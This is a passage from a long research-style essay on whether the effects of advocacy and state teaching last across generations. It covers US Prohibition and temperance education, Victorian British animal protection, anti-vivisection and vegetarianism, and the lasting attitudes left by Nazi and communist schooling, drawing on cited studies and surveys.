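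No adequate study of this kind seems to exist. Francis-Tan, Tan and Zhang (2018), in *School spirit*, studied whether temperance laws and the number of liquor sellers before birth affected the later education of people born between 1900 and 1925. Evans, Helland and colleagues (2015), in *The Developmental Effect of State Alcohol Prohibitions*, linked state bans to the education and obesity of Second World War recruits. Both studies concern the effects of alcohol on children's development, not what schools taught them about it. When García-Jimeno estimates a city's moral views, he assumes rather than finds that people aged 15 to 44 were more opposed to Prohibition than others.

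States passed their laws at different times, so researchers could compare people who went to school just before and just after each law, much as Slotwinski and Stutzer did with women's suffrage in Switzerland. But a state may have passed its law because opinion there was already turning against alcohol, and a law does not show what teachers taught.

Modern lessons about alcohol and other drugs have had modest effects. *Effects of state education requirements for substance use prevention* (2018) used surveys of over a million young people between 1976 and 2010 and found that laws requiring such lessons lowered recent alcohol and marijuana use among final-year high school students by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. If Hunt's lessons had shifted adult votes by a similar amount, repeal would still have won easily.

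*Age, Period, and Cohort Effects in Alcohol Use in the United States* (Keyes, 2022) found that Americans born after the Second World War drank more than earlier cohorts. Temperance teaching could explain why the earlier cohorts drank less. But *Trend analysis and modelling of gender-specific age, period and birth cohort effects* found a similar pattern in Britain, where people born before 1930 were more likely to abstain than those born in the early 1960s. Britain never banned alcohol, so the earlier American cohorts might have drunk less even without Prohibition. But Britain also had a temperance movement, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of temperance campaigning.

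The drys had counted on cohort replacement, expecting habitual drinkers to die off and children raised under Prohibition to grow up abstinent. But the youngest voters in 1933 were 21 and had been seven or eight when Prohibition began, so nobody raised entirely under it could vote on whether to keep it. Although campaigners had got their message into the schools, novelists and film-makers were making drinking look attractive, and many college students came to see Prohibition as part of a stifling older order.

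### Why the ban collapsed

Prohibition may have lost support because people saw its effects. García-Jimeno distinguishes moral views about drinking, which change slowly, from beliefs about the effects of a ban, which can change quickly. In his model, each city's residents watch the local homicide rate, revise their beliefs about Prohibition and decide how strictly to enforce it. In the published version (2016), he attributes a 15 per cent rise in the homicide rate to enforcing Prohibition, and estimates that the alcohol market recovered to 60 per cent of its former size as cities adjusted their enforcement.

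In state and local referendums, the share of votes against Prohibition rose by about 10 points in the South, 20 in the Midwest and West, and 30 in the Northeast. The businessman John D. Rockefeller Jr. was among those who changed sides. He still believed alcohol was harmful but decided that Prohibition had increased drinking and crime. His case fits the model well, but the model assumes that moral views hardly change, so it cannot show that other people's views on drinking stayed the same.

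Blocker gives more weight to the Depression. In the 1928 presidential election, the year before the stock market crashed, Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, easily beat Al Smith, who opposed it. By then, voters had already heard the arguments about crime and federal power. After the crash, opponents of Prohibition could also promise jobs and tax revenue. Federal revenue from spirits had fallen from $365 million in 1919 to less than $13 million in 1929. Prohibitionists had claimed that their policy brought prosperity, which made it easier to blame them when the economy collapsed.

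The 1928 election is weak evidence that voters still wanted Prohibition, because Smith faced hostility as a Catholic and the economy was doing well under the Republicans. Opposition to Prohibition was substantial before the Depression. In a newspaper straw poll that drew about 1.7 million votes, only two of 47 states had majorities for Prohibition as it stood, according to Time's *PROHIBITION*. The readers who took part may not have been typical voters, but New York had repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, and three other states had done the same by 1928.

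The ban was also stricter than many of its supporters had expected. Congress defined "intoxicating" only after the states had ratified the amendment, when it passed the Volstead Act. The act covered any drink with at least 0.5 per cent alcohol, although brewers had expected moderately strong beer to stay legal. Voters who had wanted to close saloons could no longer legally buy a beer to drink at home. A milder law might have survived, but the drys had little reason to compromise while they were winning.

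The movement depended heavily on Baptists, Methodists and other evangelical Protestants. Catholics, Jews, Lutherans and many immigrants were more tolerant of drinking, and they were numerous in the large northern cities. Time reported a survey of Episcopal clergy in which 501 called Prohibition a success in their area and 1,304 did not. During the 1920s, the Anti-Saloon League's insistence on strict enforcement aligned it with the Ku Klux Klan. The movement's narrow base made it hard to win over the cities. But the base was much the same when the movement won in 1919, so it alone cannot explain why support later fell.

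Wealthy businessmen funded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, while hundreds of thousands of women joined the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform. Blocker thinks these groups gave an effective outlet to a demand for repeal that they had not created, partly through the plan to hold elected state conventions. An essay by FEE, a free-market think tank, cites Michael Munger and Thomas Schaller's conclusion that repeal did not come from "a wholesale change in preferences of citizens". The large swings in the referendums are compatible with that conclusion if voters changed their minds about the law but not about drinking.

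Crime and evasion seem to have weakened support for Prohibition before 1929, especially in places that had never much wanted it. The Depression then helped repeal win the required two-thirds majorities in Congress and approval from three-quarters of the states.

### Drinking after repeal

After Prohibition, Americans returned to their old drinking habits only gradually. Annual consumption peaked at 2.6 US gallons of pure alcohol per person of drinking age before Prohibition and was 1.2 gallons just after repeal. It rose to about 2 gallons in the 1950s and 2.4 in the 1960s, and passed the old peak only in the early 1970s. Blocker concludes that Prohibition taught many people to drink moderately or abstain, or helped them to keep doing so.

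If consumption would otherwise have stayed at 2.6 gallons, the reduction shrank from 1.4 gallons just after repeal to 0.6 in the 1950s. On that assumption, 43 per cent of the effect remained after about twenty years and none after forty. But 2.6 gallons was the highest level since the Civil War. The effect had disappeared by the 1950s if measured against the 1900 level of roughly 2 gallons. The Depression also makes the initial reduction look larger, because many people could not afford to drink.

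Gallup (2026) has asked Americans since 1939 whether they drink alcohol or are total abstainers.

| Year | Total abstainers (%) |
|---|---|
| 1939 | 42 |
| 1945 | 33 |
| 1958 | 45 |
| 1977 | 29 |
| 1996 | 42 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2026 | 45 |

Blocker notes that the share of abstainers fell only from 42 per cent in 1939 to 38 per cent in 1960, which he takes as a sign of Prohibition's lasting influence. But the figure dropped to 33 per cent and rose to 45 per cent between those dates. Sampling error may explain some of these swings, and some people in 1939 may have been reluctant to admit to drinking. Still, the series does not show the steady decline one would expect as the generations taught temperance in school died.

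A large minority still supported a ban after repeal. In Gallup polls from 1936 to 1942, about two in three Americans said they would vote against bringing Prohibition back, and in 1945, 32 per cent said they would vote to make the country dry. Around 40 per cent in 1938 and 1939 thought young people would be better off under Prohibition. Six states stayed dry after national repeal, though four of them allowed beer. The last state ban ended in 1966, and some counties, mostly in the South, still forbid the sale of alcohol.

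Blocker suggests that the most powerful legacy of Prohibition is the belief that it failed. This belief influenced Alcoholics Anonymous, a self-help group founded in 1935. The group taught that some people cannot drink safely, whereas temperance campaigners had claimed that anyone could become an addict. The movement's defeat also discredited some of its claims about health, as medical researchers who rejected temperance ideas began to deny links between drinking and disease that their predecessors had accepted.

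### The recent decline in drinking

In both 2025 and 2026, 54 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they drank alcohol, the lowest share since the series began. The share of Americans who think that one or two drinks a day are bad for health rose from 28 per cent in 2018 to 53 per cent in 2025, and was 51 per cent in 2026. Gallup's *U.S. Drinking Rate at New Low as Alcohol Concerns Surge* connects the decline in drinking with research suggesting that no amount of alcohol is safe. Keyes explains that older studies seemed to show that moderate drinking protected the heart, but newer methods have undermined that finding.

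Age differences fit the health explanation. In 2026, 62 per cent of adults under 35 thought moderate drinking harmful, compared with 45 per cent of those aged 55 and over, and the younger group was less likely to drink. Yet in 2025, people who thought moderate drinking harmful were as likely as others to say that they drank. Among drinkers, 49 per cent of those who thought it harmful had had a drink in the past week, compared with 69 per cent of the rest. Concern about health therefore better explains why drinkers have cut down than why more people say they abstain.

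The share of Republicans who drank fell from 65 per cent in 2023 to 46 per cent in 2025, although Republicans were less likely than Democrats to think moderate drinking harmful. It rose to 53 per cent in 2026, so part of the fall may have been due to chance.

Religious objections to alcohol do not seem to have caused the recent decline in drinking. The Christian Post's *Polling on religion and drinking in the US* links weekly worshippers' lower rate of drinking to the old view that drinking is immoral. But their rate was 48 per cent in 2026, the same as in 2023, according to Good Faith Media's *Alcohol Consumption in U.S. Remains at Record Lows*. Over the same period, the rate for all adults fell from 62 to 54 per cent, so the decline came from people who worship less often or not at all.

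More recent advocacy may have contributed. Indiana University's *Cycles of Social Reform* treats the campaigns of groups such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving as a new cycle of anti-alcohol reform, which pressed for harsher drink-driving penalties, warning labels and a minimum purchase age of 21. Keyes attributes part of the fall in teenage drinking to the higher age limit. These campaigners wanted to prevent road deaths and illness, and did not need to persuade anyone that drinking was a sin. They were also not building on a widespread belief left over from Hunt's lessons, since from 2001 to 2011 only about a quarter of Americans thought moderate drinking was bad for their health.

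## Victorian animal protection and vegetarianism

British reformers campaigned for animals in the same decades that Americans campaigned against drink. Animal protection societies opposed beating and baiting animals, anti-vivisectionists opposed experiments on live animals, and vegetarians opposed eating meat. Concern about visible cruelty became law two centuries ago and has remained in law since. Anti-vivisection and vegetarianism were weak by the 1940s and revived from the 1960s, much as the women's movement did after its quiet decades.

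### Cruelty in the street

The Irish MP Richard Martin persuaded Parliament in 1822 to ban cruelty to horses, cattle and sheep, though many MPs laughed at his bill. Until then, harming an animal had been a crime only if it belonged to someone else. In 1824 a group that included leading opponents of slavery founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which became the RSPCA in 1840. The government provided no money for enforcement, so the society hired inspectors and prosecuted offenders itself.

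The early law required little of most people. Courts could convict only someone who had acted "wantonly and cruelly", so a man who whipped a goat pulling a cart went free after saying he was trying to make it move. Parliament banned bull-baiting and cockfighting in 1835 but not fox-hunting, a sport of the landed classes. The historians Richard French and Anita Guerrini argue that many supporters of animal protection cared less about animals than about how a taste for blood might affect the urban poor. Hilda Kean, in *Animal Rights* (1998), gives more weight to the sight of suffering animals, which was unavoidable in crowded cities.

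No government has since tried to bring back baiting, and the law has become stricter. Hunting foxes with dogs has been illegal in England and Wales since 2005. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 requires owners there to meet their animals' needs as well as avoid cruelty. Since 2021, courts there have been able to jail people for up to five years for cruelty.

### Experiments on animals

Vivisection, the use of live animals in experiments, was still uncommon in Britain when the journalist Frances Power Cobbe began to campaign against it. In 1875 she founded what became the National Anti-Vivisection Society. A year later Parliament passed the Cruelty to Animals Act. Hamilton's *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876* describes it as the world's first law to regulate animal research. Experimenters needed a licence and had to use anaesthetics unless they had a special certificate. The act also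 set extra conditions for experiments on dogs, cats and horses.

*Law and the Laboratory* (2021) reports that the act stayed in force for a century and created a small but vigorous inspectorate. But Bates judges in *The Research Defence Society* (2017) that it did nothing to reduce the use of animals. The table's official counts to 1961 come from Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament. The 1970s figure comes from Understanding Animal Research's *Animal research statistics*, and the last figure from the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026).

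| Year | Animal experiments in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| 1878 | 481 |
| 1900 | 10,839 |
| 1910 | 95,731 |
| 1917 | 55,542 |
| 1939 | 954,691 |
| 1961 | 3,896,581 |
| Mid-1970s | about 5.5 million |
| 2025 | 2.54 million |

The 2025 total is the lowest since Parliament replaced the 1876 act in 1986, but it includes 1.22 million procedures for breeding genetically altered animals. The other 1.32 million procedures are close to the number scientists performed in 1944, though the counting rules have changed.

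The number of animal experiments grew almost ninefold between 1900 and 1910, when anti-vivisectionists were at their most active. They had also split over strategy in 1898, when the National Anti-Vivisection Society voted 29 to 23 to seek partial restrictions while it waited for a complete ban. Cobbe left and founded the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, which demanded a complete ban at once.

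There were no opinion polls, but petitions suggest that many people wanted at least to keep dogs out of laboratories. In 1906 the British Union collected over 400,000 signatures for a bill to protect dogs, and a similar petition in 1927 had a million. Signing was easy, a caution Huzzey raised about the anti-slavery petition of 1814, and someone who signed for dogs might not have minded experiments on rats. Still, Bates thinks the supporters of animal research could never have raised a large petition.

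Parliament rejected all of these bills. In 1913 a committee voted by 13 to 12 to allow experiments on dogs under anaesthetic, which defeated the bill's purpose, and in 1919 the government ordered its MPs to vote against another. Much of the opposition came from the Research Defence Society, which physiologists had founded in 1908. In 1921 its income was under £750, less than one anti-vivisection society spent on stationery. But it could call on the few dozen MPs with medical or scientific training, who used up the time available for debate. Four ministers in the first Labour cabinet, formed in 1924, had supported an anti-vivisection league before the war, but none of them acted on that support in office.

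Anti-vivisection therefore lost in Parliament while much of the public still sympathised with it. Public support seems to have collapsed later. In 1942 six anti-vivisection societies opposed the diphtheria inoculation of troops, which gave the Treasury a reason to withdraw their charitable status. The House of Lords refused to restore it in 1947. By then most people seem to have accepted that medical progress needed animal experiments. In polls from the 2010s, about two-thirds of Britons could accept such experiments for medical purposes if there was no alternative.

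New laws then increased the demand for animal tests. After thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects, Parliament passed the Medicines Act 1968. According to Understanding Animal Research's *History of animal research*, the act sped up the growth in animal use. Animal use has since fallen by more than half from its peak. The Home Office lists scientific priorities, the economy and new technology among the influences on the total, so the fall alone is not evidence that campaigners won.

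### The Vegetarian Society and its successors

Reformers founded the Vegetarian Society in 1847, and even at its Victorian height it had only a few thousand members. Gregory, in *The vegetarian movement in Britain c.1840-1901*, treats the movement partly as an "ultra-temperance movement", with local temperance leaders among its organisers. He found more local societies than earlier historians had noticed, but most did not last long. Walton (2009), reviewing Gregory's later book, describes the movement as small but culturally significant, and says it had declined and recovered once before the twentieth century.

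The recovery began around 1875. In the 1880s and 1890s vegetarian restaurants, clubs and societies appeared across London, according to the University of South Wales' *What George Gissing’s fiction reveals about vegetarianism in Victorian London*. Mohandas Gandhi, who was studying law in the city at the time, later called vegetarianism its "new cult".

The movement lost ground again between the world wars. In 1944 some members of the Vegetarian Society who also rejected milk and eggs asked for regular space in its magazine. The society refused, so they set up the Vegan Society, whose co-founder Donald Watson popularised the word "vegan".

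In recent polls, somewhat under a tenth of British adults say they are vegetarian or vegan, a far larger share than the Victorian movement ever reached. Some avoid meat for their health or the environment and have no moral objection to killing animals. National diet surveys found that average meat intake fell from about 104 grams a day in 2008–09 to 86 grams in 2018–19. But British slaughterhouses still kill about a billion chickens a year, so far more animals are killed for food than in Cobbe's day.

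### Why concern for horses and dogs lasted

Harris gives more weight to patterns that recur across several movements than to the history of any single movement. The three British campaigns can be compared in this way on a small scale, because they shared a country, a period and some supporters.

The personal sacrifice each reform required explains part of the difference. Few people lost anything when beating a horse became a crime, and motor vehicles later took most horses off the streets, whereas vegetarians have to give something up at every meal. That may be why vegetarians have always been a minority, but changes in the price of meat do not explain when their numbers rose and fell. Vegetarianism grew in the 1880s, just as refrigerated ships began to bring cheap meat from abroad, and it revived later, when meat was even cheaper. The opinion article *A timeline of reaction* (spiked, 2001)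 blames intensive farming for weakening concern about animals, but such farming spread mainly after the Second World War, when the movement had already shrunk.

Material sacrifice also fails to explain what happened to the dog bills, since keeping dogs out of laboratories would not have taken food or money from the average voter. Voters might have lost future treatments, however, so medicine's reputation mattered. Bates notes that all but thirteen of the Nobel prizes for medicine awarded in the hundred years from 1901 involved research on vertebrate animals. Each discovery made a complete ban harder to defend. Yet the petitions for dogs more than doubled between 1906 and 1927, while medicine's reputation was rising. Before the Second World War, that reputation seems to have influenced MPs more than the public.

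The First World War cannot fully explain why anti-vivisectionists failed to curb animal experiments, because the steep rise in experiments began long before 1914. During the war, anti-vivisectionists campaigned against compulsory vaccination, MPs called them unpatriotic, and newspapers largely stopped covering them. The war also drew attention and money away from animals. Bates writes of a large wartime increase in animal use, but the official count fell from 88,158 in 1913 to 55,542 in 1917. Both could be right if the count left out military experiments.

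The vegetarian movement had also shrunk in the middle of Victoria's reign, without a war to cause it. During the Second World War, the government rationed meat and gave registered vegetarians extra cheese instead. Rationing continued until 1954, but fourteen years of limited meat did not turn most Britons against eating it.

Class shaped the early cruelty laws, which punished carters and cockfighters long before fox-hunters. But it does not explain why anti-vivisection failed, since both duchesses and trade unionists supported the cause. In 1909 or soon after, when the Research Defence Society considered breaking up an anti-vivisection procession in south London, it learned that "Battersea roughs" would guard the banners. Vegetarianism was more of a middle-class cause, and it had less to offer families who could seldom afford meat.

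Animal protection also had the largest organisation for children. Catherine Smithies started the first Band of Mercy in 1875, modelling it on the Bands of Hope, in which children pledged not to drink alcohol. Members promised to be kind to animals, and they sang and heard stories about them. The RSPCA took over the movement in the 1880s. Vegetarians also ran children's clubs, but these were far smaller.

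This fits the idea that views formed early last longest, but the temperance movement reached even more children and still lost. No study seems to have compared members of the Bands with similar children who never joined. Many former members would have been adults by the 1920s, so the Bands may have helped produce the million signatures for dogs. Even so, the number of animal experiments rose past 300,000 a year by 1928.

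The most convincing explanation is that the law against cruelty required little personal sacrifice and was enforced. The RSPCA had inspectors and an existing law, and children grew up in a country where beating a horse was already a crime. Anti-vivisectionists faced a profession that worked out of sight and had allies in Parliament. Vegetarians had no law to rely on and had to persuade each person separately.

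Dogs and horses kept their special status even in laboratories. British law has favoured dogs, cats and horses for 150 years. It now gives them and primates more protection than other animals, and researchers who want to use them must show that no other species would do. Dogs accounted for 2,889 procedures in 2025, about 0.2 per cent of experiments. Mice are cheaper and easier to keep, which explains much of why so few dogs are used.

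### What the revival inherited

spiked dates the return of animals as a major moral issue to the 1960s. Some of those who brought it back had direct links with the Victorians. Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* (1964) described intensive farming to a shocked public and led the government to order an inquiry. She had grown up in a vegetarian family, and her father, Stephen Winsten, had written a biography of the Victorian vegetarian Henry Salt.

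Salt was a former schoolmaster who wrote *A Plea for Vegetarianism* (1886) and *Animals' Rights* (1892). Gandhi had promised his mother not to eat meat in England, but he wrote that reading the *Plea* made him a vegetarian by choice. Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) became the best-known book of the revival, later said that modern writers had added little to Salt's essential case. His remark shows that the arguments were similar, but it isn't evidence that he learned them from Salt. Singer became a vegetarian after meeting other students at Oxford who were already questioning how people treat animals.

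The movement's influence is easier to trace through its organisations. Cobbe's British Union still exists under a new name, as Understanding Animal Research's *Why the anti-vivisection movement took an absolutist view* points out. In 1924 two of Salt's associates, Henry Amos and Ernest Bell, started what became the League Against Cruel Sports, which campaigned for eighty years before Parliament banned fox-hunting with dogs. Another interwar group, now the Universities Federation for Animal Welfare, commissioned the 1959 book that urged scientists to replace animals, use fewer of them and reduce their suffering. Those principles now guide the regulation of British laboratories. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto went further and promised to work towards phasing out animal testing, according to Pressat's *Stagnation persists in snail-paced government response to animals used in GB testing* (2025).

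However, an organisation, or just its name, can outlive its original views. By 1934 the Research Defence Society counted a change in the RSPCA's attitude to research among its main achievements. According to spiked, the RSPCA's American counterpart opposed anti-vivisection in the 1950s and sold animals from its pounds to laboratories. In 1972 militants who sabotaged hunts called themselves the Band of Mercy, but they took little besides the name from Smithies and the children who sang with her.

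Much of the revival was new. Factory farming gave campaigners a target no Victorian had seen, and philosophers gave the cause its first standing in universities. Ritvo (2010), another reviewer of Gregory's book, asks how closely Victorian vegetarianism resembled today's. Many Victorians linked vegetarianism with sobriety, bodily purity or unorthodox religion, whereas their successors talk more about farms and the climate. Harrison's book might have found readers without any vegetarian societies, so some revival would probably have come anyway. The older groups most likely sped it up and gave it experienced people, publications and money.

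Vegetarianism was weaker in 1950 than in 1900 but much stronger by 2000, which does not fit a simple model in which the effect of advocacy shrinks with each generation. Bisin and Verdier's model fits better. It predicts that parents in a small minority make an extra effort to pass on their values, and Harrison's parents may have done so.

An opinion survey during the quiet years would probably have missed the movement. If a society had 5,000 members among 35 million adults, a poll of 1,000 adults would have had about a one-in-seven chance of including a member. A researcher who found none would reasonably have reported that the campaign had no lasting effect.

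## What Nazi and communist teaching left behind

Temperance lessons and the Bands of Mercy were only one influence among many on the children they reached. The governments of Nazi Germany and the communist countries controlled schools, youth groups and the media at once, so their effects suggest how much deliberate teaching can do at its strongest. These governments also gained and lost power on known dates, so researchers can compare people who grew up under them with people born somewhat earlier or later.

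People may keep for life what such teaching taught them as children, and the effect then shrinks as they die. It can outlive them if they also pass it on to children who never had the lessons. A survey fifty years after a regime fell can find a strong effect among people who were taught under it, even if they passed none of it on.

### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

Between 1933 and 1945, German schools taught racial ideology throughout the curriculum. Young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to the subject. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for the effects of this teaching in surveys from 1996 and 2006, using answers from 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents in 264 towns and cities.

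They defined committed antisemites as people who answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. About 4 per cent of all respondents met this definition, compared with about 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s. After adjusting for education, sex and several other characteristics, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it than everyone else. Compared with the 1930s group, the share was less than half as high among people born in the 1940s and about a third as high among those born after 1950.

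Ageing alone does not explain this pattern, because people born in the 1920s were older but less likely to be committed antisemites. This also counts against the indoctrination explanation, since many of them had spent longer in Nazi schools and youth groups. Voigtländer and Voth think that the most fanatical young men born in the 1920s died in the war, many after volunteering for the Waffen-SS, a Nazi force with very high casualties. Fewer men of that age had survived in places with more antisemitic activity. Women born in the 1920s were unusually likely to be committed antisemites, which supports their explanation.

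Another difficulty is that the youngest members of the 1930s cohort were only about six when the war ended. Voigtländer and Voth cite research showing that preschool children can already favour their own group and dislike others. But this cohort also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation as children, and comparing birth decades cannot separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of Nazi lessons.

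Voigtländer and Voth also tested whether other kinds of propaganda mattered. Towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members did not show a larger rise in antisemitism among the young. They conclude that schools and youth groups probably caused most of the rise. They inferred this by elimination, because every town had Nazi schooling and there was no unexposed group for comparison.

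The teaching had most effect where antisemitism was already common. From the 1890s, parties with a purely antisemitic programme stood in German elections, and in some districts they won more than 40 per cent of the vote. About a century later, nearly 8 per cent of respondents were committed antisemites in the third of places where these parties had done best between 1890 and 1912, compared with just over 2 per cent in the third where they had done worst.

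This link was much stronger among people who grew up under the Nazis. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that where the antisemitic parties' vote share was 10 percentage points higher, there were 4.4 more committed antisemites per 100 people born in the 1930s. Among people born in other decades, there were only 0.4 more per 100, which could easily be due to chance.

Existing prejudice seems to have strengthened Nazi teaching without being essential to it. Voth estimated that in places where antisemitic parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were still about 4 percentage points more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Some of those places had no antisemitic candidate to vote for, so the votes may understate how much prejudice existed there. Even so, his estimates support a weaker claim than his statement, reported by The Durango Herald, that indoctrination has to be "compatible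 to something people already believe".

### What their children believed

People born in the 1930s had most of their children between the mid-1950s and the mid-1970s, and few Germans born in that later period are committed antisemites. The 1930s cohort made up about 17 per cent of the sample, so its extra 5.8 points added about one point (0.17 × 5.8) to the share of committed antisemites among all respondents. Its surviving members are now at least 86, so that effect has almost disappeared.

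Parents may still have passed on some antisemitism, since the low share in later cohorts might have been even lower if the Nazis had never ruled. Voigtländer and Voth found signs of this. In towns where the 1930s cohort had unusually many committed antisemites, people born after 1945 were also more antisemitic than elsewhere, as were those born after 1975. The pattern held when they accounted for how each town had voted before the First World War. Older residents may have influenced younger ones, though some unmeasured feature of the towns could have affected both.

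*(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, an earlier working paper by the same economists (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), suggests that neighbours mattered as well as parents. Old voting patterns predicted modern attitudes less well in places that took in many ethnic Germans fleeing from the east after the war. This would happen if children partly copy the people around them, as in Bisin and Verdier's model, because the newcomers brought views from elsewhere.

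After 1945 the Allies ran a large campaign against Nazi ideology. They licensed newspapers, revised school curricula, dismissed or imprisoned hundreds of thousands of people and made citizens watch films about the Holocaust. The working paper found less antisemitism in the former British and Soviet occupation zones than in the American and French ones, even after accounting for past voting.

Voigtländer and Voth's explanation is that people resented investigations that reached much of the population, while the British seemed fairer because they concentrated on major offenders. If this is right, a campaign against a prejudice can help preserve it. But the comparison is only suggestive, because it covers just four zones, which differed in many other ways.

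### Antisemitism in East Germany

The Soviet zone became the German Democratic Republic, a communist state that made opposition to fascism part of its official ideology. When it joined West Germany in 1990, foreign observers worried about antisemitism in the east, but the first surveys found much less there than in the west. Bergmann, Heyder and colleagues compiled 19 surveys from 1991 to 2021 in *Antisemitism in East and West Germany*. The table combines respondents who fully agreed that Jews have too much influence with those who partly agreed.

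| Year | West Germans (%) | East Germans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 42 | 20 |
| 1996 | 35 | 21 |
| 2006 | 12 | 12 |
| 2016 | 30 | 32 |
| 2021 | 15 | 17 |

The surveys used different answer scales and interview methods, which explains some of the jumps from year to year. Comparing the two columns within a year is safer. East Germans were half as likely as West Germans to agree in 1991, but by 2006 the difference had disappeared.

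An earlier study by Bergmann and a colleague, summarised by Bergmann and colleagues, found that the oldest East Germans kept their lower level of antisemitism between 1996 and 2006. Antisemitism rose most in the youngest cohort, which had mostly grown up after unification and became more antisemitic than West Germans of the same age. The official teaching therefore seems to have lasted among people who had lived with it for decades, but not to have reached those who came of age after the East German state had disappeared.

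There are other possible explanations. Under communism, East Germans had good reason to give officials the approved answer, and some may still have been giving it in 1991. Bergmann and colleagues also found that agreement rises with age after the mid-fifties, and they warn that their data cannot cleanly separate age from cohort. They suggest that people who were young during unification may have been more vulnerable to later economic crises, which would be a different reason for their antisemitism than the loss of antifascist lessons.

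### What the state should provide

East Germans had also lived in a country where the state took responsibility for nearly everyone's income and care. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln (2005) found that East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, especially if they were older and had spent longer under communism. The difference was shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln calculated that it would vanish in one to two generations, or 20 to 40 years in the version published in 2007.

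Their data came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a repeated survey of the same households. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who should provide financial security for families, the unemployed, the sick, the old and people needing care. In 1997, East Germans were 14.8 to 17.8 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say that this was wholly or mainly the state's job.

When the panel survey repeated the questions in 2017, the gaps between East and West Germans had narrowed by between 4.4 and 11.5 points since 1997. On four of the five questions, most of the narrowing had happened by 2002. The gaps narrowed partly because West Germans came to favour state provision more. In 2017, 69 per cent of West Germans thought the state should support the unemployed, compared with 74 per cent of East Germans.

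The panel surveyed 2,327 of the same people in all three years. Among them, East and West Germans moved closer on most questions between 1997 and 2002, but on average not significantly after that. Between 2002 and 2017, the gap in support for the unemployed narrowed by 6.8 points in the full sample but by only 0.5 in this group. The later convergence therefore came mainly from younger cohorts replacing older ones. East Germans seem to have revised their views somewhat in their first dozen years under the new system and changed them little after that.

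People born after reunification never lived under communism, so any East–West difference among them must come from something else. The 2017 survey included nearly 900 people born in the 1990s. Those with at least one parent who had lived in East Germany gave more pro-state answers on all five questions, though the difference was reasonably clear only for support to families and the old. Being born in the east made no measurable difference after controlling for where the parents had lived. The young people's answers also resembled their parents', which suggests that families passed on these views more than schools or neighbours did.

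Views on the state therefore show signs of lasting both in the people who were taught them and in the next generation. Nazi antisemitism shows clear signs of lasting in the people who were taught it, but no clear signs of passing to their children. This may be because parents in united Germany could openly argue for a generous welfare state, while antisemitism had become a public taboo. But this contrast is uncertain, because the young East Germans were still under 30 and might change their minds.

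If the gaps kept narrowing at the pace they did between 2002 and 2017, they would take another 98 years to close for care of the sick, 144 for the old and 208 for people needing care. These estimates depend on very small changes. For the sick, the gap narrowed by 1.5 points in 15 years, or 0.1 points a year, and at that rate the 9.8 points remaining in 2017 would take 98 years to close. If the true narrowing had been 3 points, the estimate would be 49 years, and if it had been half a point, 294. The measured narrowing was too small to distinguish from zero, so the data are also compatible with a gap that never closes.

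The calculation also assumes that the gap shrinks by the same number of points each year. If it shrank by the same proportion each year, half of it would remain after about 73 years and it would never quite reach zero. Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln's forecast of 20 to 40 years shows the danger of assuming a steady pace, because it projected the rapid change of 1997 to 2002 forward just before change slowed. The future pace depends largely on what young Germans think, and the sample behind the longer projections left out everyone born after 1988.

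### Older differences between East and West

Treating these gaps as effects of communism assumes that East and West Germans would otherwise have held similar views. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the two populations differed long before there were two German states. The Allies drew the border along existing state and provincial boundaries, so it separated regions with different histories.

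In the 1925 census, blue-collar workers made up 36 per cent of the labour force in the counties that would become West Germany, compared with about 47 per cent in the future East. Left-wing parties won 25 per cent of the vote in the west in December 1924 and 41 per cent in the east, where the communists did nearly twice as well. The gap in communist support was even larger among counties within 100 kilometres of the later border. Protestants in the future East were also less likely to take communion in the 1900s, so communism cannot have caused all of the later difference in religious practice.

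Migration probably widened the gap in political views between East and West Germans. About a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West between 1945 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961. These migrants were better educated than the West Germans they joined, and more often self-employed or in white-collar work. Later surveys found that they wanted a smaller role for the state than other West Germans did. Their departure would have left East Germany more favourable to state provision even if communist schools and newspapers had persuaded nobody.

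The strongest evidence that communism had an effect is that the gap was largest among older people, who had lived under it longest, and that individual East and West Germans became more alike once they shared a system. Neither point fully answers Becker and colleagues. The oldest East Germans were also those who had chosen to stay before 1961, so migration could help explain why they stood out. Convergence after 1990 shows that people respond to the system they live under, but not how far apart they would have been without the division. Becker and colleagues ask researchers to treat estimates like these more cautiously, though they do not claim that communism had no effect. Some of the gap that seems to have lasted may never have come from communism.

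### Communist countries outside Germany

In *Communism's Shadow* (2017), the political scientists Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker compared citizens of post-communist countries with people elsewhere. Their evidence comes from many countries, so it does not depend on where the Allies drew one border. On average, people in post-communist countries supported democracy and markets less and state welfare more. The longer people had lived under communism, the closer their views were to its ideology.

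Two of Pop-Eleches and Tucker's results fit poorly with the idea that teaching works by reaching children. Adult years under communism mattered more than childhood years under it. Attitudes to gender equality were an exception to the pattern, although communist governments had officially promoted equality for decades. Adults may have learned more from what the state did for them than from slogans. East German women, for example, had jobs and nurseries but still did most of the housework.

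A study of China comes closer to isolating the effect of lessons. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new high-school textbooks in different provinces in different years. *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, used a survey of Peking University students to compare those who had used the new books with those who had just missed them. The new books made students view China's system of government more favourably and free markets more sceptically, much as officials had intended.

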